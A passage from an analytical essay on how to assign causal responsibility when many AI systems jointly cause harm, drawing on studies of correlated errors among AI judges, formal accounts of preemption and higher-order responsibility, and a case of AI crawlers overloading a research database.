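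More recent models also share errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, used GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges that picked the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. To measure the lost information, Hossain and colleagues calculate how many independent judges *n* correlated ones are worth:

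*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

where *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors. The three judges are worth 1.4 independent ones. Ten judges built from smaller open-weight models, with an average correlation of 0.21, are worth 3.5. At that correlation, even 10,000 judges would be worth fewer than five.

Changing providers may not help much. In the same study, leading models from different companies were about as correlated (0.42) as leading models from the same company (0.40). Pairing a leading model with a small open-weight one reduced the correlation to 0.07. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) found something similar with pairs of agents in which one hands a task to the other. When both agents ran the same small model, both failed on 90% of the tasks on which at least one failed. Giving the second agent a different model weakened the link between their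 failures, but choosing that model from a different company didn't weaken it further.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) tested 38 models on ten benchmarks. It measured how similar two models were by how much space a compression program saved when it compressed their texts together, after adjusting for how often each character appeared. On a scale where 0 means no more shared errors than chance would predict, the most similar pairs averaged 0.167, and even the least similar averaged 0.086.

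A majority vote doesn't necessarily correct shared errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. At least one of 15 models was right on 98% of the questions, but their majority vote was right on 84%, compared with 91% for the best single model.

Not every study finds that the leading models fail alike. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) measured how far models' responses deviated on 62 tasks. Eight models had an average correlation of 0.90, but Claude and Gemini had a correlation of only 0.12 with each other and less than 0.20 with the eight. Whether models fail alike seems to depend on the task and the measure, so an investigator should test the models involved on the kind of failure that occurred. These studies also measured errors on tests and set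 tasks, which may not predict whether deployed systems will do the same damage at the same time.

### How far back does the cause go?

If the developer's release was a but-for cause of the outage, so was everything else the release depended on. The developer couldn't have trained the model without chips and electricity, so the companies that supplied them would also have a degree of responsibility of 1, far more than any of the 10,000 systems that sent the requests. This seems to trace responsibility too far back. The problem remains even if a rival chipmaker would have filled the order, because the modified definition lets us hold fixed the fact that the rival didn't supply the chips.

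Halpern's normality rule excludes some of these suppliers. An electricity company that cuts off a paying customer is less normal than one that keeps supplying it, so imagining a cutoff can't show that the electricity was a cause. A developer that finds and corrects a serious fault is at least as normal as one that releases a system with the fault, so the rule allows that comparison.

A chipmaker and a developer also differ in their degree of blame. A chipmaker would have thought it had almost no chance of contributing to this outage, so its degree of blame is close to 0. A developer that saw the fault in testing and expected most operators to use the model has a degree of blame close to 1. Cases in between are harder, such as that of a developer that knows some customers will misuse its model but not which ones or how.

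Both answers rely on what is normal or foreseeable as well as on the causal structure. This seems acceptable, because we can use a list of but-for causes to find where someone could have prevented the harm, but not to decide who should have prevented it. The objection would succeed only if we treated degree of responsibility as a measure of guilt.

People don't seem to excuse a developer just because it is distant from the harm. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, participants rated the developer of an AI system that hacked bank accounts as highly causal. Including the developer in the scenario lowered the causal ratings of the human user but not of the AI. However, the scenario involved a single chain of contributors, and a developer is much closer to the harm than a chipmaker.

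### When other systems step in

The count of 9,001 assumes that the systems don't respond to one another. Suppose instead that only 1,000 systems run at a time, and that if one stops, one of the other 9,000 replaces it.

In a causal model that omits the waiting systems, each active system is a but-for cause, because the other 999 are not enough to take the site down. An engineer who relied on this model would expect to save the site by stopping one system, but a waiting system would replace it and the site would still fail.

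We can correct the model by adding a variable for whether a replacement starts. No active system is then a but-for cause, because a replacement would start if it stopped. But if we hold the new variable at its actual value of 0 and stop one system, only 999 are left and the site stays up. So each active system is a cause by itself, with degree 1/2 because we have to hold one variable fixed. The waiting systems are not part of any cause. This is preemption, as when Suzy's rock reaches the bottle before Billy's.

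Other systems may make up for only some of the loss. Suppose all 10,000 are running, and the rest double their request rate if any stop. If 9,001 stop, the other 999 produce as much traffic as 1,998 did before, and the site still fails. At least 9,501 would have to stop to keep the site up. The modified definition still counts groups of 9,001 as causes, because it lets us hold the other systems' rates at their actual values. That is reasonable for explaining what happened, but someone planning a remedy has to account for how the other systems would respond.

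The reverse is also possible. If the other systems would copy one that held back, that system alone could be a but-for cause.

### Deciding in turn

Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, ask whether any one agent could have guaranteed that the harm would not happen, whatever the others did. An agent that could have done so, but didn't, is *counterfactually responsible* for the harm. If the harm occurs and no agent is counterfactually responsible for it, there is a *responsibility gap*.

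In their example, factories A and B each have 20 kg of pollutant, and it takes 15 kg to kill the fish in a river. If the factories decide at the same time, neither can guarantee that the fish will live. If A decides first and B knows what A did, B can save the fish if A has held back.

| Who dumps | Responsible if they decide simultaneously | Responsible if A decides first |
|---|---|---|
| A only | nobody | nobody |
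| B only | nobody | B |
| both | nobody | nobody |

Deciding in sequence therefore shrinks the gap but doesn't close it. Jiang and Naumov compare sequential decisions to traffic rules that settle which driver must give way. Their standard for responsibility is stricter than the but-for test. If only A dumps, A is a but-for cause of the fish's death but is not counterfactually responsible, because B might have dumped too.

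To deal with the remaining gap, Jiang and Naumov define *second-order responsibility* as responsibility for the fact that nobody is counterfactually responsible. If A had held back, either the fish would have lived or B would have been responsible for killing them, so A is second-order responsible whenever it dumps. If three such factories decide in turn, there can be a second-order gap too, and the first factory is then third-order responsible. Jiang and Naumov prove that if *n* agents each act once, in sequence, someone is always responsible at order *n* or lower.

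This result is less reassuring for 10,000 systems. Suppose all of them send requests in a known sequence, and 1,000 are enough to take the site down. If we apply the definitions step by step, the first 1,000 systems are responsible, but only at order 9,001. The other 9,000 are not responsible at any order, because the site is already certain to go down by the time they act. This resembles Tuck's view that only the votes that reach the threshold elect the winner. Under the definitions, the later systems are excused for the same reason as factory B when both factories dump, even though B knowingly released enough to kill all the fish.

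The main alternative, as in Parfit's rule, is to hold responsible the smallest group that could have prevented the harm. If factory A doesn't dump, but B and then C do, B and C are responsible together. Jiang and Naumov worry that B and C will blame each other. Their own approach avoids this by making B alone second-order responsible, but it leaves C with no responsibility.

### When a group acts as one agent

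If the members of a group work together closely enough to look like a single agent, a further question is whether to treat the group as one. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, propose doing so if it predicts what the group does. They require the simpler causal model, with one decision-maker, to faithfully represent the detailed model with many.

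A group can pursue a goal that none of its members has. One example is a common kind of machine-learning system with two parts, an *actor* and a *critic*. The actor chooses actions that the critic predicts will earn a high reward, and the critic tries to predict rewards accurately. Neither part aims at the true reward, but together they behave like an agent that does.

The test needs a safeguard, because we can describe anything as an agent that is indifferent to every outcome. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour would be different in at least some other circumstances. They also compare voting rules by how far each makes the voters act like a single agent.

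On this approach, a group is not one agent just because its members share an origin. Ten thousand copies of a model may serve different customers and overload a website by accident. But if the copies divide up the site's pages and reassign the work when some of them are blocked, we could use one variable for the group's plan. The plan would be a but-for cause of the outage if the site would have stayed up without it. This wouldn't settle how to divide responsibility among the copies, or between them and whoever set the group up.

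### AI crawlers at a public database

*AI Scrapers vs Wikibase* (Miller, 2025) describes how many AI crawlers, programs that collect web pages for AI companies, together overloaded a research database at the Pratt Institute's Semantic Lab. By the end of September 2025, the database was receiving about a million requests a day. Its small server slowed down, requests timed out, and staff had to keep restarting it.

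Miller analysed about two weeks of server logs. Only 15% of the traffic came from bots that identified themselves. Most of the rest looked like ordinary web browsers, but there were far too many of them for such a small site. More than half of all traffic came from Brazil, which he took as a sign of a large scraping operation there. The most active bot that identified itself, OpenAI's GPTBot, visited about 10,000 of the database's entries and used 7 GB of bandwidth.

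These figures don't show whether the harm was overdetermined, because Miller doesn't report how many requests the server could have handled. Suppose that 550,000 of the daily requests came from Brazil and 450,000 from elsewhere.

| Daily requests that overload the server | Cause under the modified definition |
|---|---|
| 400,000 | traffic from Brazil and from elsewhere together |
| 500,000 | traffic from Brazil only |
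| 800,000 | each by itself |

The number of requests may also be a poor measure of each system's contribution. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) cites the Wikimedia Foundation's estimate that bots account for about 35% of Wikimedia's page views but more than 65% of its most demanding requests. Bots tend to read unpopular pages, which nearby servers are less likely to have stored.

It is also unclear how many contributors there were. Miller tried banning a dozen addresses at a time, and new ones immediately replaced them. Other systems may have been waiting to step in, which would be preemption, or one operator may have kept changing addresses. If it was one operator, a causal model should have one variable for the operator instead of one for each address. The lab eventually reduced the load by routing its traffic through Cloudflare, a service that can filter or challenge suspicious visitors as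 a group.

The problem continues. *'Swamped by bots'* (Otis, 2026) reported in November that bots collecting AI training data were overwhelming university library websites. Some site owners can measure the traffic from individual crawlers. *99% of My Website Traffic Is Bots* (PatronView, 2026) reports that Amazon's AI search crawler was reading 117,000 of PatronView's pages a day.

According to heise online's *AI crawlers can overload servers*, the web delivery company Fastly attributed 52% of AI crawler requests between April and July 2025 to Meta, 23% to Google and 20% to OpenAI. But these percentages cover traffic across many sites, so they don't show which company's crawlers would have been enough to overload any particular site. To find out, a site's owner would need to record each crawler's load and test how much load a copy of the server can take.
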